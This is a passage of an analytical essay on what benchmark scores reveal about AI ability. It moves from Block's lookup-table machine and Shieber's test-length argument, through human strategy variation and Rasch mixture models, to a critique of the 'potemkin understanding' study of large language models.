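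He then describes a machine with that capacity. Its programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one party makes sense throughout. The list is enormous but finite. The programmers might give the machine a consistent personality by choosing the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the series that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the series that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for an hour.

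Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Whenever it makes a good joke, a programmer had already written it as a reply to that exact conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

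This is a problem both for judging by results alone and for accepting any general algorithm. The system that memorised section one's addition test fails on any new sum, but Block's machine never gets a new input because its table covers the whole target domain. That coverage makes it a general algorithm, and no sample of questions could reveal that it only looks up answers. Hu and colleagues' complete table of products raises the same problem for multiplication.

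Block rejects the idea that a being must solve problems the way people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might draw inferences directly from sentences, while the other first translates them into a more logical language. Block says that denying the Martians' intelligence because of this difference would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism, as he defends it, rules out at least one kind of processing as a source of intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't require all intelligent beings to think the same way.

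Block considers the objection that he favours systems that resemble us. He replies that his machine's fault is a lack of "richness", and that a difference in processing alone would not count against it. He suggests that richness may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it.

A few passages lean towards requiring human-like processing. In a footnote, Block suggests that "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind human information processing belongs to, provided that it belongs to just one, which would again make it doubtful that the Martians are intelligent. Near the end, he imagines a robot that behaves exactly as you would because its computer works out your reactions from a complete theory of your psychology. He doubts that the robot thinks, even though it follows your mental processes closely. The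 computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, reports that Block later said this went too far. The argument about the lookup machine depends on neither passage and excludes only extremely simple processing, and both the school adder and the remainder solver do more than that.

### Why nobody could build it

Block estimated how large the machine's list would be. He assumed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible series of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the size doesn't matter because a definition of intelligence has to hold for every logically possible machine, including ones that nobody could build.

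This seems right as a reply about definitions. But a benchmark score is evidence about a machine that someone has built, so an explanation that no real machine could fit is not a serious alternative.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque describes how a person could produce correct sums without adding. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. In Levesque's "Summation Room", a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up each total in a book. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on to the twentieth, where the total is printed.

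A book like this needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>100</sup>. Most estimates are nearer 10<sup>80</sup>, which strengthens his argument. Cutting the list to ten numbers still leaves 10<sup>100</sup> entries. Since the order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, the book could include only sorted lists. That would reduce the number of entries by a factor of up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, but more than 10<sup>93</sup> would remain.

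| Task | Entries in a full table | Could someone build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add two three-digit numbers | 810,000 | Yes, easily |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 10<sup>20</sup> | At about the limit of storage in 2009, according to Levesque |
| Add ten ten-digit numbers | 10<sup>100</sup> | No |
| Add twenty ten-digit numbers | 10<sup>200</sup> | No |
| Converse for an hour | 10<sup>1500</sup>, on Block's rough figures | No |

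Storing only part of the table hardly helps. If the table held 10<sup>20</sup> answers to the ten-number problem, the chance that it included a random list would be 1 in 10<sup>80</sup>. A single correct total is therefore overwhelming evidence against a bare table, provided that nobody knew the question in advance. A lucky guess is far more likely, at roughly one in 23 billion, but a solver that gets such sums right time after time must have some way of working them out.

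Levesque describes a method for adding numbers that would fit in a pamphlet, with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and four short procedures. The first procedure looks up a sum in the table, and the second uses the first to add one digit to a running total. The third applies this to a column of digits, and the fourth works through the columns from right to left, writing down a digit each time and carrying the rest. Levesque argues that anyone who memorises this pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. This is persuasive, and it shows that a lookup table is not a problem in itself. Whether it is one depends on how much of the task is done by lookup.

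### How long a test has to be

Shieber makes the same argument about conversation, starting from what a sample can show. Suppose that a system gives sensible replies in at least 75% of *k* randomly chosen conversations. The probability that a system able to handle less than half of all possible conversations would do so well is below

$$e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. So a modest sample can establish a general capacity with a tiny chance of error.

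The second step is about memory. If a conversation contains *n* bits of information, there are about 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible conversations, and a table that covers half of them needs about half that many entries. Shieber calculates that the universe can hold at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> exceeds this once *n* reaches about 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits are about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the table for conversations of about 800 words would not fit. Shieber later tightened the calculation. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) makes the limit depend on the size of the store and how densely it can hold information, and a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test that a memorising machine could pass at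 no more than a few seconds.

The argument does not overturn all of Block's conclusion. Block had already considered adding to the definition a condition that the system must avoid an explosion in the resources it needs. He answered that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns internal processing. Shieber accepts that some such condition is necessary, but replies that a behavioural test can show whether a real system meets it, so the lookup table can be ruled out without inspecting the machine's internals. He claims only that Block's argument fails to show that passing the test is insufficient for intelligence. Levesque goes further and maintains that no book could produce fluent Chinese without teaching its reader Chinese. His argument is much stronger for addition than for Chinese, because he can write out the pamphlet for addition.

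All this requires questions that are chosen at random and kept secret, and benchmark questions often aren't. Shieber observes that such a test convinces only the person who asked the questions. Someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the system's makers knew them beforehand, as in a rehearsed product demonstration. Published benchmarks are also small enough that the size of the universe doesn't prevent a system from storing the answers. MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each, so each answer takes two bits and the whole answer key takes about 3.5 kilobytes, plus whatever is needed to recognise the questions.

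### Small programs with rare mistakes

Even with fresh random questions, the argument from resources rules out only tables that are too big to exist, not a small program that is nearly always right. One such program is a more careful version of the rule-of-thumb solver from the addition test that checks six columns for a carry instead of two. Its instructions are about as short as the school adder's. When it adds two ten-digit numbers, it makes a mistake only if a carry has to travel through at least six columns where the two digits add up to nine, which happens in about one random sum in 700,000. On a test of 10,000 random sums, it has a better than 98% chance of a perfect score.

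Shieber's threshold is much lower than this, since his sample needs to show only that a system can handle half of all conversations. He chose a low threshold because people also sometimes say senseless things. That is reasonable for testing whether a system can converse at all, but the threshold would be far too low for a bank's addition program.

How much the rare mistakes matter depends on who chooses the inputs. If the inputs arrive at random, one error in 700,000 sums may be tolerable. But anyone who knows how the careful solver works can take a few seconds to write a sum it will get wrong. Researchers found similar situations in Go, where programs stronger than any human player lose. Looking at the method and asking where it would fail, as with the essay graders, is a much quicker way to find such cases than testing a larger random sample.

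### From matching behaviour to a matching mechanism

Because of multiple realizability, a model could match people closely, down to their error rates on different kinds of question, while using a different mechanism. Researchers are often tempted to infer from such a match that the model works as people do. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin wrote out the logic of this argument in a 2023 paper on inferences between brains, behaviour and artificial neural networks. The argument is that if a network used the same mechanism as people, it would match their behaviour, and that because it does match their behaviour, it uses the same mechanism. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained when someone may have washed a car.

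Matching people's scores doesn't prove that a model uses the same algorithm they do, though a shared algorithm may still be the best available explanation. The same score is some evidence of one. The evidence would be much better if the model also made human mistakes, took longer on the sums that take people longer, and improved with the same hints. Its strength depends on how many other mechanisms would produce the same pattern, and nobody has a list of those mechanisms for large neural networks.

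The fallacy is less of a problem for the claim that a model has an ability. After a good test on long sums, a researcher might think there is a 50% chance that the model is a school adder, a 30% chance that it is a remainder solver and a 20% chance that it is a rule-of-thumb solver that has been lucky so far. The probability that it adds as people do is then 50%, but the probability that it can add is 80%, because it can add if it uses either of the first two methods. If a colleague thinks of another general method and the researcher moves 20 points to it from the school adder, the probability that the model adds as people do falls to 30%, but the probability that it can add stays at 80%. To lower the probability that it can add, the colleague would have to think of a plausible shortcut.

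## Do people themselves solve test items in one way?

People add numbers in several ways, so there is no single human method for a model to match. Schools teach the column method for work on paper. To add 43 and 26 in their heads, some adults add the tens and then the ones, while others go from 43 to 63 to 69. Psychologists have found similar variety in how people solve tests of reasoning and spatial ability, and testers have had to work out when those differences matter.

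### Building the answer or eliminating the options

Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test without words. Each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options. If the top two rows each contain a diamond, a triangle and a square, and the bottom row has a triangle and a diamond, the answer must contain a square. Harder items combine several rules.

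People solve such items in two main ways. In *constructive matching*, they work out what the missing figure must look like and then search for it among the options. In *response elimination*, they try each option in the gap and discard those that don't fit. *Adaptive reasoning* (Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow, 1984) used eye movements to study both methods in a related task, geometric analogies. People with lower reasoning ability seemed to eliminate more, especially on harder items. The study concludes that a theory of the task must allow for people changing method as items get harder.

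Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, tracked the eye movements of 38 six-year-olds, 43 nine-year-olds and 51 adults. The adults solved 24 Raven's items, and the children solved 24 easier items of the same kind. People who work out the answer before checking the options should study the grid for longer first, while people who eliminate options should look back and forth between the grid and the options more often. Nine-year-olds waited an average of 3.9 seconds before first looking at the options, and six-year-olds waited 2.2. Those who waited longer tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.76 among six-year-olds, 0.35 among nine-year-olds and 0.49 among adults. François Vigneau and colleagues had found in 2006 that adults who worked out the answer first did better on Raven's items.

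But people don't stick to one method. On harder items, the adults studied the grid for longer before looking at the options and also went back and forth between the two more times in total, so they seem to have used both methods more. Building the answer strains memory more, which may be why people with good memories do it more. So it's unclear how much the method itself improves scores.

People who answer by elimination still have to notice how the figures are related before they can reject an option. But elimination alone wouldn't work if they had to draw the missing figure. Yang and Embretson had a similar worry about a quantitative test that people answer by studying the incorrect options.

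People can also find different rules in the same item. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, recorded the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while solving Raven's items, and asked another 22 to explain their rules after each answer. In some items, more than one rule is correct. For example, if a row shows an arrow pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock, one person may see three directions that every row must contain, while another may see an arrow that turns 120 degrees at each step, and both get the right answer.

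### Children who switch methods

For years, psychologists believed that young children do simple sums by starting from the larger number and counting on by the smaller one, so for 3 + 6 a child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". Under this "min model", the time a child takes should rise steadily with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America repeatedly found that it did.

The psychologist Robert Siegler nevertheless concluded that the model was wrong. In a 1987 study, he timed children as they solved sums and asked them how they had found the answers. When he averaged the times over all the sums, they rose steadily with the smaller number, as earlier researchers had found, but the average combined several methods. A Macmillan textbook figure based on Siegler's work shows that four- and five-year-olds usually remembered the answer to an easy sum like 2 + 2 but often counted from one for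 a harder sum like 4 + 3. Average times could therefore rise with the smaller number even if no child counted on from the larger one.

This is a problem for anyone who uses timing to test whether a computer adds the way people do. A program that counted up from the larger number might fit children's average times perfectly but match few individual children on most sums.

Children don't settle on one method as they get better, either. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine methods for sums like 34 + 68, and that the fifth graders used more of them than the third graders.

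### The mental abacus

A more unusual method is to calculate by moving beads on an imaginary abacus, which people can learn to do with enough training on a real one. Each column of beads represents one digit of a number. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who used this method and concluded that they hold the abacus in visual memory as a series of columns, each stored separately. Verbal interference disrupted these children's calculations less than those of people who didn't use the method, which suggests that the children were not calculating in words.

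To add 347 and 285, an abacus user typically starts on the left, going from 347 to 547, then 627, then 632. Someone using the standard school method starts on the right. Both rely on place value, so both are "human-like" if that means using the same concepts as people. If it means taking the same steps in the same order, at least one of them doesn't qualify, even though both are people.

The requirement could be loosened to allow any method that competent people use, but it would then need a criterion for which methods count. The criterion can't be how common a method is, since most people have never used a mental abacus and no examiner would mark its users down for that. Presumably the mental abacus counts because it gives right answers to sums in general, but so does the remainder solver's method. If a school taught children to add by remainders, the remainder solver would become human-like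 without any change in how it works.

### Two items that change places

When people use different methods, testers face a technical problem, because an item that is easy by one method may be hard by another. *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1987) gives an example from spatial tests. Test-takers see two drawings and decide whether the second could show the same object after a turn. Some people rotate the object mentally, which gets harder the further it has to turn. Others compare its features one at a time, which gets harder the more features there are. If item A needs a turn of 60 degrees and has three features to compare, while item B needs a turn of 180 degrees and has only one, A would be easier for people who rotate the object and B for people who compare features.

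A standard statistical model of test answers, named after the mathematician Georg Rasch, gives the probability of a right answer as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Mislevy and Verhelst let $b$ depend on the method. In their invented figures, items A and B have difficulties of −1 and 1 for people who rotate, and 2 and −1 for people who compare features. For a person of average ability ($\theta = 0$) within each group, this gives:

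| Method | Item A right | Item B right | Expected score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the object | 73% | 27% | 1.00 |
| Comparing features | 12% | 73% | 0.85 |

The ordinary Rasch model gives each item only one difficulty. If everyone has average ability and three-quarters of them rotate the object, 58% will get A right and 38% will get B right, so A appears easier. If only half rotate it, 43% will get A right and 50% will get B right, so B appears easier even though the items are the same.

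The ability scale has the same problem. On ten items like A, the average rotator's expected score is 7.3 and the average feature-comparer's is 1.2. On ten items like B, their expected scores are 2.7 and 7.3. Which of them appears more able therefore depends on which items the tester chose. On the two-item test, the ordinary model assigns the same ability to someone who solves only A and someone who solves only B, though they probably used different methods.

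A *mixture model* deals with this by treating the test-takers as a mixture of groups, one for each method. The probability of a pattern of answers $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_k \pi_k \int P(x \mid \theta, k)\, g_k(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of people who use method $k$ and $g_k$ is the distribution of ability among them. The tester estimates these quantities from everyone's answers and then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely it is that a particular person used each method. Mislevy and Verhelst add a middling third item and assume that a quarter of people compare features. If someone fails A but solves the other two items, the probability that this person compared features rises from 25% to 72%.

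The calculation needs a theory that predicts which items will be hard with each method. It also assumes that each person uses one method throughout, which is often false for matrices and children's sums. Rijkes and Kelderman later relaxed that assumption in *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*, which allows for switching between methods and illustrates this with 484 Dutch children who solved balance-beam problems. The need for a theory is harder to avoid, especially with an AI model that may be using a method nobody has described.

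Testers can easily miss that people are using different methods to answer a test. Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people taking a four-item test, of whom 200 guessed at random. The ordinary Rasch model still fitted the answers acceptably, so a good fit to a single scale is weak evidence that everyone worked in the same way. More items, response times, or records of which wrong options people chose would help testers detect the difference.

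Mislevy and Verhelst also say that test makers usually try to minimise the effect of different methods, because this effect makes total scores less reliable. Some of the apparent uniformity in human test data may therefore come from how testers choose items. An item that is equally fair to people who use rotation and people who compare features may still be much easier or harder for a language model that does neither.

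### When equal scores mean the same thing

Testers have a general requirement for comparing groups, called *measurement invariance*. People with the same ability should have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta, G] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta],$$

where $X$ is the score and $G$ is the group. (A stricter version requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same.) Testers often check this for groups such as boys and girls or speakers of different languages, but the groups can also be users of different methods. The requirement allows one group to be better than another on average, and it doesn't say that everyone must work in the same way.

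Whether the two-item test meets the requirement depends on what ability it is meant to measure. The average rotator has an expected score of 1.00 and the average feature-comparer 0.85, but being average at rotating and being average at comparing features are not obviously the same level of one ability. If the ability is judging whether two drawings show the same object, the construct is outcome-defined. Ability is then the share of right answers across the target domain, and the test treats both groups fairly if its mix of items matches that domain. If the ability is mental rotation, the construct is process-defined. The feature-comparer's score then doesn't measure the construct at all, and a better mix of items won't help.

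A test can therefore be valid even when people solve it in different ways, as long as their methods belong to the construct and the scores mean the same thing. Using a mental abacus on an arithmetic test clearly meets these conditions. Comparing features isn't part of the construct in a spatial visualisation test, although Mislevy and Verhelst report that people can solve some of those tests that way.

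The evidence from Raven's matrices is less clear. Mislevy and Verhelst describe an unpublished study by K. S. Macrae in which groups of different ages and educational backgrounds had similar total scores. People with an academic background were much more likely to use an "algorithmic" method and less likely to use a "holistic" one. The algorithmic method helped more on some kinds of item than on others, so the groups' scores might have differed on another selection of items. Similar average scores are therefore not enough to establish measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in each group.

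The same caution applies to comparisons between people and AI models. If a model and a group of students both score 80%, the model can clearly solve many of the items. But we would need more evidence to conclude that it reasons as well as the students, because it may have failed on different items and may do much worse, or much better, on the rest of the target domain.

### Limits that people share

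Defenders of a human-like process can accept this variation but reply that it has limits. People have similar eyes, similarly small short-term memories, and broadly similar ways of learning. Carpenter and colleagues found that all their students worked through the matrices in small steps, comparing figures in pairs and finding one rule at a time. The students differed mainly in how well they found abstract rules and kept track of several goals at once. Even the mental abacus seems adapted to human memory, since its users store it column by column. Testers rely on these shared limits when they judge what else a person who solved the items can probably do. Some researchers add that people misunderstand a concept in only a few structured ways. An AI model may share none of these limits.

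In another experiment, Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students the same method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player must first clear the pile above it, which means first clearing the pile above *that* pile's largest disc, and so on, while remembering all the unfinished steps. Students who made more errors on the puzzle also made more on Raven's matrices, with a correlation of 0.77.

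A short computer program can follow the method that the students learned. It would make no errors, because a computer can easily store a list of unfinished steps, but this would not show that it is good at Raven's matrices. The students' performance on the puzzle indicated how well they would do on the matrices because remembering those steps was difficult for them. So a model's score may mean something different from a person's even when both use the same algorithm, and requiring a human-like algorithm would not fix this.

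The reply is therefore a good reason not to assume that a model's score means what the same score would mean for a person. It is a much weaker reason to deny that the model has the skill, since the program can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Schools may also be unable to teach children to add long numbers by remainders, because the children would lose track of the remainders. That would be a limit of children's memory, and the remainder solver would still add correctly.

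## Why might a test built for people need a person-like solver?

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil can add fractions might ask ten questions and, if the answers are right, trust the pupil to add other fractions too. Ten can be enough because pupils get fractions wrong in a few familiar ways. Many add the tops and then the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5, and the teacher can include a question that catches this. A model that misunderstands fractions in a way no pupil has might get all ten right and still get other sums wrong.

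Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, writes that testers assume people haven't memorised a vast collection of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers one question correctly can also answer a very similar one. A business professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell tested the same concept in different words, the answer was incoherent. A current model would probably do better, but not all such inconsistencies depend on the question being hard. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which changing the order of the multiple-choice options could affect performance, though the order matters little to a person who knows the answer.

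### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn the worry into a formal argument. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all text strings relevant to a concept. For "haiku", this would include every short poem. An *interpretation* is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that assigns 1 to the strings considered valid and 0 to the rest. Only one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people can have, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of all interpretations that language models can have.

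Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, has a wrong interpretation, and all of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues think that human misunderstandings are generally like this, few and structured. A tester can therefore look for a *keystone set* $S$, which is a smallest set of strings that no person who misunderstands the concept gets entirely right:

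$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \ \implies \ f = f^*.$$

A model can get everything in $S$ right and still have a wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call each string that such a model gets wrong a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built. Their main result is that keystone sets are a valid test of understanding in models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$.

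To illustrate this condition, suppose that any three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables is a haiku and that only five poems exist. Two are about a bus stop, and the others are about rain, snow and a frog.

| Interpretation | 1: bus stop, 5-7-5 | 2: rain, 5-8-5 | 3: snow, 5-7-5 | 4: bus stop, 4-7-5 | 5: frog, 5-7-5 | Right on 1 and 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ($f^*$) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
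| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Person who thinks haikus must also be about nature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

If people make no misreadings other than these two, poems 1 and 2 form a keystone set. The person who insists on nature gets the bus-stop haiku wrong, and the person who accepts anything gets the rain poem wrong. Both poems are needed because neither one is misjudged by both people.

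Model A classifies both keystone poems correctly but rejects the frog haiku, so the frog haiku is a potemkin, whatever the reason for the mistake. Model B rejects every haiku and accepts every other poem. No person understands the concept that way either, but Model B gets both keystone poems wrong, so it doesn't undermine the test.

So the condition $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$ is sufficient but not necessary. The test is valid as long as no wrong interpretation available to the model agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$. There are 31 wrong ways to label five poems, and seven of them get poems 1 and 2 right. The keystone set remains valid for any group of solvers that has none of those seven, however strange their other misreadings are. Mancoridis and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that human benchmarks are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but their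 result doesn't establish that. Elsewhere they give the weaker condition, that passing a keystone set guarantees success on other tasks if there are no potemkins.

The weaker condition is still hard to check. Teachers know how pupils misread a concept because they have marked thousands of answers, and nobody has a comparable list for models. Someone who knew about Model A could add the frog haiku to the test, but three other wrong labellings would still pass. If a solver might have any of the 31 wrong labellings, the keystone set would have to include all five poems. Short tests are possible because the range of misunderstandings is small, and we don't know how small that range is for models.

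### What kind of likeness does the argument require?

An interpretation records only which strings a solver accepts, not how it decides. The solver that adds by remainders has the correct interpretation of addition, so it can't produce a potemkin, and neither can a complete lookup table. The argument therefore supports requiring that when models *misunderstand* things, they do so as people do, or at least in ways the test would catch. It gives no reason to reject a model that gets everything right by an inhuman method. In Marr's terms, the argument applies to the computational level and doesn't restrict the algorithm.

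The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of test. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a random sample of exam questions is good evidence about other questions of the same kind, as it was for three-digit sums. The problem arises when someone uses the score as evidence about different tasks, such as explaining an idea to a client or noticing that it applies to a new problem. Someone who thinks only results matter could reply that the tester should sample those tasks directly. That is a good reply when someone can list the tasks, but exams are attractive partly because they seem to make such a list unnecessary.

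### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition of each concept as the keystone, because they trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

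The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. *Classification* meant labelling something as an example of the concept or not. *Generation* meant producing an example that met further constraints, and *editing* meant changing an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

In some very odd failures, GPT-4o stated a rule correctly and then broke it. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to explain the ABAB rhyming scheme, it said that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled the blank with "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no. It also stated that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third side, and then offered 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2.

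The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where random guessing would be wrong half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
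| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The doubling makes the first figure look worse than the other two, even though the models made fewer errors in classification. Doubling would make sense if a model answered some questions correctly and guessed at random between two answers on the rest, because an error rate of 27.5% would then mean that it guessed on 55% of the questions. But few models behave like that, and a reader who sees 0.55 will naturally think that more than half the answers were wrong. The plain error rate would have been clearer.

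### Are these failures unlike people's?

No people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues write that people who understand the concepts would not fail as the models did, but they chose the examples they print because people would not typically make those mistakes. "Soft" for "out" is certainly a strange mistake, but it is hard to know whether most of the other failures are equally strange without giving the same tasks to, say, a hundred students who had defined the concepts correctly.

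Some of those students would fail as well, because people can recite definitions they can't apply. Physics teachers have known since the 1980s that many students can state Newton's third law and still think that, in a collision, a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the lorry. If people can define a concept without understanding it, the definition isn't a keystone for that concept, and a later failure is not a potemkin in the formal sense. The failure may just reflect the same gap between reciting and understanding that students have.

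In one version of the paper, Mancoridis and colleagues write that we would trust someone who can define a haiku "and provide a few examples". Their experiment asked only for the definition, which is a weaker keystone. To address this objection, they simulated longer keystone sets that also required up to four correct classifications, and then looked at ten further questions. Longer sets improved the results only modestly, which is evidence that the weak keystone was not the whole problem. However, the standard may have been severe, because if all ten answers had to be right, a solver with 95% accuracy on each question would meet it only about 60% of the time.

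The tasks may also have been hard in ways that have little to do with the concept. The seven models failed an unweighted average of about 71% of the generation tasks in game theory but only about 16% of those on psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it wrote or edited examples of biases. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A program checked the result. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would need several attempts at this, and some would give up. About four-fifths of the editing answers also came from game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

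Classifying biases had a different problem, which is that the right answers are less clear. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the answer counted as correct was the one chosen by at least two of three psychologists. The models disagreed with this majority in 31% to 41% of cases. But whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. In game theory, where answers are clearer, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the examples.

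The formal framework also treats any departure from $f^*$ as a misunderstanding. But people who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables, and we treat this as a failure of performance, not competence. A fair comparison would give models the same allowance, perhaps by asking each question several times and counting only the errors that recur.

So the experiment is good evidence that these models could often define concepts they couldn't reliably use. But the argument depends on the models having misunderstood those concepts in ways people don't, and the experiment is much weaker evidence of that.

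### Models that mark their own work

Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for failures without relying on human judges. They asked nine models for examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts, then asked each model whether its own examples fitted. A model that consistently applied a wrong definition of a slant rhyme should still classify its own examples as slant rhymes. On average, a model's judgement contradicted its earlier answer in about 11% of cases (0.22 on the doubled scale), which suggests that some of the failures came from conflicting representations of a concept. The rate varied widely between models. It was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

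The second procedure starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it has to write five new questions that test the same concept, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate query. A model that marked every answer correct would do well at this, so it also has to write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that. Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

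In the published example, a Claude model correctly answers a question about second cousins and then writes one about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answers that the two are third cousins, which is right, but then grades this answer as wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether the answer or the grade was mistaken, because a model that understood the concept would neither give a wrong answer nor reject a right one. They call the rate of such failures a lower bound, since the model may also approve wrong answers unnoticed.

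That holds only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model may also miscalculate or write an ambiguous question. Or it may fail to introduce a real error when asked to, and the grader will then correctly accept an answer it was supposed to reject. The two measures also seem to detect different things. If both detected the same incoherence, models that contradicted themselves about their own examples should also have done worse at grading. Across the nine models, the correlation was about −0.5. Nine models are too few to conclude much from a negative correlation, but o3-mini, which was the most consistent about its own examples, still had a rate of 0.66 in the grading procedure.

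### Is this still true of newer models?

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. There seems to be no published rerun of the benchmark on 2026 models, so we can't assume its rates describe current systems. The reasoning models had low rates of self-contradiction, which suggests that at least part of the problem was already shrinking.

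Later findings on related questions are mixed. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually still state the relevant concept correctly. Its example is again GPT-4o, which recited the rational root theorem but didn't apply it properly. PotARCin has extended the idea to abstract puzzles.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has falsified a definition. Every model missed the falsification in 69 definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one simpler model rejected. One definition described redundant parts that stay inoperative "until a failure occurs", omitting that the failure must be in a primary element. A reasoning model filled in the missing words. This is a failure at a task where accuracy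 matters, but it doesn't look especially inhuman, since a busy engineer might well read the sentence the same way.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, suggest why the ability to explain something is less closely tied to the ability to do it in a model than in a person. In people, the abilities to explain something, predict it and reason about it occur together often enough for us to treat them as coming from a single understanding. Drawing on research into the internal workings of language models, they argue that a model's answer instead comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which may reinforce or override one another. They acknowledge that the human brain also does many things at once, but think its abilities occur together reliably enough to justify the usual inference to a single understanding.

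If they are right, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. A wrong answer is also weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because the model may have had a sound procedure but used a worse one. Concluding from "soft" that GPT-4o had no grasp of rhyme relies on the same assumption about people as concluding from its definition that it did.

### What people expect after a right answer

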